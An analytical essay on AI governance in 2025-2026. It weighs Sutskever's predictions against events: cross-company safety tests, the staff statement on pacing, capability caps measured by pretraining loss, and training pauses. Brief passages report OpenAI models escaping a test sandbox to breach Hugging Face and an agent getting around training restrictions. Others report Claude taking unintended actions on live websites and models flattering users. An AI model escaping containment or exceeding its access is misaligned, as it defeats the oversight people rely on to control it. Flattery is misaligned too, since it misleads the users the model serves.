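Most people could not try Mythos Preview, but by Anthropic's own account, the model and the project "sparked broad conversations" with governments and within the software industry. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and a programmer can confirm a flaw without using the model that found it. When outsiders can check an AI's work this easily, they may not need to see the AI to appreciate its power, contrary to Sutskever's claim that showing it is the only way.

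It is harder to tell whether the announcement made rivals speed up. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, as part of a trend it had long warned about. If they would have built those models anyway, announcing Mythos did little harm and gave defenders time to prepare. But a forecast made after the announcement cannot show how much of rivals' progress was a response to hearing about Mythos.

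### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought that openness would cause an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, explains why he changed his mind. He now thinks that rivals will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that the Chinese government will find out about American progress whatever the public knows. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

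Secrecy also has dangers. Kokotajlo expects a company with AGI to hide it for months while using it to automate research and build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether those systems were aligned. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that this group believes is aligned. If the group were right, it would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

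Kokotajlo proposes that companies keep the weights secret but reveal what their unreleased models can do. Once its models passed a set level, a company would publish its best internal test scores, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, and publish a "safety case" arguing that it is not endangering the public. He admits that this would help some bad actors find things out sooner, and he is not confident about the details. Sutskever's argument could support the same proposal, since people who see only released models may be months behind what companies already have.

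In the two-company example, Kokotajlo's view would mean that both companies are already racing. A demonstration that makes the prize look bigger would then do little harm, and one that makes the risk look bigger might persuade them to stop. But real companies can race more or less hard, and Google's reaction to ChatGPT suggests that it had not been racing as hard as it could. And even if rivals were already working as hard as they could on methods that were about to stall, seeing SSI's learner would give them a reason to try something else.

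### Waiting for people to see

Mowshowitz called Sutskever's approach "defeatism", because it implies that people can respond to powerful AI only once they see it in action. By then, he argued, they will probably have lost most, and perhaps all, of their ability to steer what happens. He described the approach as a plan to "muddle through". His criticism is a little unfair, since Sutskever wants people to see AI "in advance", while it is still weak enough for them to respond. But Mowshowitz is right that showing people AI is not a complete plan. For example, Sutskever suggested that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but said he was not sure how to do it.

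Mowshowitz's later position allows that events could change people's minds. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he held that no truly low-risk path remained and that the best option, at least until the next major "warning shot", was to moderate the race so that alignment research had more time. An alarming incident, the usual meaning of "warning shot", is more likely than an impressive product to frighten companies without making the potential rewards look bigger.

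The claim that people must see AI to understand it can also become a reason to keep building it. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, has the subtitle "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On that reasoning, companies should keep building stronger systems until the public is convinced, even though each new system leaves less time to act on what people have learned. Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed that if superintelligence will require a global treaty, "we should stop antagonizing China", a way to build trust without showing anyone a stronger model.

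## Sutskever's predictions and the events of 2025 and 2026

Sutskever predicted cooperation between AI companies two years before his interview with Patel. In *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, a TED talk he recorded on 17 October 2023 as OpenAI's chief scientist, he argued that as people saw what AI could do, they would take AGI more seriously and act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest". He expected competing companies to share technical information to make their AI safe, and thought governments might do the same.

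His main example was the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded that July to work together on safety research and standards. He also mentioned OpenAI's promise to help another company, rather than compete with it, if that company was far ahead and AGI was very close. OpenAI had published the promise five years earlier, long before ChatGPT. Its leaders evidently took AGI seriously before seeing anything like it, so the promise is a poor example of people changing their behaviour because of what they see.

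In 2025 Sutskever told Patel that he had predicted such collaboration in a talk "about three years ago". He probably meant the TED talk, although he had given it only two years earlier.

### The four predictions and the wish for a cap

Sutskever made four predictions in the 2025 interview:

- Companies that compete fiercely will start to collaborate on AI safety.
- As AI becomes more visibly powerful, governments and the public will want to do something about it.
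- When AI starts to feel powerful to the people who build it, AI companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety.
- Companies' strategies for alignment will converge.

Sutskever gave no dates for his predictions and did not say how much collaboration or paranoia would fulfill them. He also thought a human-like learner was 5 to 20 years away, so the events of a single year can support the predictions but can hardly refute them.

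He also told Patel that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would be "materially helpful", though he did not predict that anyone would agree on a cap. He worried that a sufficiently powerful system might pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that people would dislike the results.

### Cooperation on safety tests

Sutskever told Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken "a first small step". He was probably referring to an exercise in which each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed so that the tests would work. The two companies published the results in August 2025.

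OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that both followed a developer's instructions well when a user's conflicted with them. But they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to persuade them to break their rules. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

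Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models in simulated situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Each company let a competitor publish faults in its products, which is unusual in any industry. But the models were already on sale, and neither company had to slow down or reveal how it trained them. The exercise shows that rivals will cooperate on safety when they have to give up little.

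Cooperation on security has spread further. More than a hundred organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The companies all gain from better defences, and signing the letter did not require any of them to hold back a model.

### The staff statement and the proposal for shared limits

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical methods and rules that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

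Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134, while the statement's website has listed 1,171. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. They asked only for the means to slow down if necessary, though news reports such as ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the statement as a call to slow down.

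The statement did not commit the signatories' employers to anything. According to 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), Google responded with a general assurance that it develops AI safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of the company's progress since GPT-3.5 and suggested that companies adopt common limits based on it. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first was that superintelligence's capabilities relative to people should be limited, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The second was that companies should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each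 threshold.

This is the closest anyone has come to the cap Sutskever wanted, but OpenAI left out most of what would make it binding. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But until someone specifies how to test this, each company can decide for itself whether it has passed.

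The idea of a limit also predates the powerful models of 2026. In 2023 Sutskever, Altman and Brockman wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow each year. In 2026 OpenAI added its own data and a way to measure progress.

### The difficulty of measuring a limit

Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as the measure. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

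Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. His other objections, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), were that developers could change the loss figure by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

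Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models with Anthropic's index of overall capability shows the problem:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.9, they could have built o3, the most capable of the four models, but not GPT-4.5, which is weaker. Each company also calculates loss with its own code, so companies can compare how fast their loss curves fall but not the figures themselves.

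Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Sutskever predicted this kind of technical cooperation between competitors in 2023, though sharing measurements is much easier than agreeing to stop at a particular level. Kaplan also revealed more than his argument about measurement required. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his charts include three unreleased models, and the latest, from November, is clearly stronger than anything Anthropic has released.

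### Obstacles to cooperation

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work could proceed without one. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to prefer public statements to private agreements, and public statements are harder to turn into precise commitments.

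In July Nvidia also announced an alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others to build and share open-source AI security tools. 余 (2026) notes in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join. The alliance favours open tools, while those three companies keep their best models closed, so the division may be partly about business. The split is not complete, since Microsoft, IBM and several other members also signed the cyber-defence letter.

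Companies also still hide safety-relevant information from each other. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals need to trust each other about their pace of development, but they cannot see most of the best evidence about Anthropic's.

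### Caution inside the companies

Sutskever's prediction of greater paranoia has held up better. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for caution: Astra's test results and a July incident in which OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

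OpenAI paused again in September after another agent got around restrictions in a training environment and reached an outside service. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. It still stopped training and testing its newest models and decided not to resume the training run involved. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

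Anthropic reacted similarly. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. 北京商报 also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

These measures changed how the companies train and test models, but the companies kept releasing them. The September pause left ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services running. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had discussed a coordinated pause with staff, but by then OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were out by November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models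 were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The companies have become more paranoid about particular dangers, but they are also moving faster overall.

### Convergence on pace, and less on purpose

The leading companies now describe the danger in similar terms. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports Pachocki's view that developers may have to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable. Amodei has also called for pacing AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Anthropic also plans to give outside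 evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

But Sutskever expected companies to agree on what to build as well as how carefully to build it. He complained to Patel that everyone was "locked into" the idea of self-improving AI, and predicted that the companies would all come to want an AI that cares about sentient life. A year later, they are still pursuing self-improving AI, are closer to building it, and are asking how to control its pace.

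OpenAI has not adopted Sutskever's preferred goal either, which is an AI that cares about all sentient life. Altman and Brockman want AI to maximise "human empowerment" and keep people in control. Patel had objected that Sutskever's goal might not do this, because most sentient beings could eventually be AIs. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one. He also included care for people and democracy among the goals on which companies might converge, and with so many acceptable goals, some convergence was always likely.

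### Governments and the public

Sutskever predicted only that governments would have "a desire" to do something. That prediction was easy to meet, since the European Union had already passed its AI Act in 2024. Whether governments have acted on that desire is a more interesting question.

The US government has acted, although its formal policy is mild. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes much stronger action. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6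 at the government's request.

Sutskever wants people to see powerful AI so that governments will act, but one of the US government's first actions was to restrict who could use it. If the restrictions continue, officials may learn a great deal about new models while the public sees less of them.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that Trump gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI.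 Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

Americans would probably support more action. AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that a majority held this view. In the same poll, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. A single poll cannot show whether people became worried because of what they saw AI do.

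### What caused the changes

Sutskever's argument depends on why people changed their behaviour as well as whether they did. At least three explanations are plausible, and they would lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When people should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| They saw how capable AI had become | After striking releases or test results, even if nothing has gone wrong | Prepare for stronger systems and for dangers that have not yet appeared |
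| AI caused harm or nearly did | Soon after an incident | Fix the fault, then return to normal |
| It served their commercial or political interests | When acting costs them little or hurts their rivals more | Make public promises, but avoid outside checks and penalties |

Incidents best explain the pauses. OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic suspended internet access after models had crossed a boundary, and each company targeted the activity that had gone wrong. Nvidia's alliance also followed the Hugging Face breach by about two weeks, and 余 describes the alliance as a direct response to the breach.

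The cause of the staff statement is harder to identify. The statement appeared soon after the breach, which may have persuaded some people to sign. But its text is about automated AI research, a danger that had not yet caused any harm, and many of the signatories work with models that outsiders have not seen. Both facts fit the explanation based on capability better.

Incidents also cannot explain what happened before July. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because of what the model could do, and the US government issued its executive order and forced Anthropic's models off the market in June. OpenAI slowed Astra in August after test results, although the Hugging Face breach had probably made the company more nervous by then. In practice, capability and harm are hard to separate, because a model that escapes from a test environment demonstrates both.

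Several of these incidents and test results also involved unreleased models. Developers became more cautious because of what they saw inside their own companies, so their caution is evidence for Sutskever's prediction about paranoia but not for the claim that AI must be released to produce it. Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023, early results from a reasoning-model project convinced him that he would see machines smarter than people in his lifetime. He and a colleague spent that night at the office "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". The results were enough to worry him, but OpenAI built and sold stronger models for the next three years before he proposed common limits.

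Commercial interest probably played some part too. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI would give competitors time to catch up, and suspected that its September pause was partly publicity. Abandoning a training run is an expensive way to get publicity, however. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of chips loses less by pausing training, because it can use them to serve customers.

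Sutskever said in 2023 that companies would cooperate out of self-interest, so evidence of self-interest would not necessarily count against him. But it matters whether they want to avoid a disaster or to look responsible while they compete. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to give up sales before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic gave up such sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, although it also gained publicity and could charge selected customers a high price.
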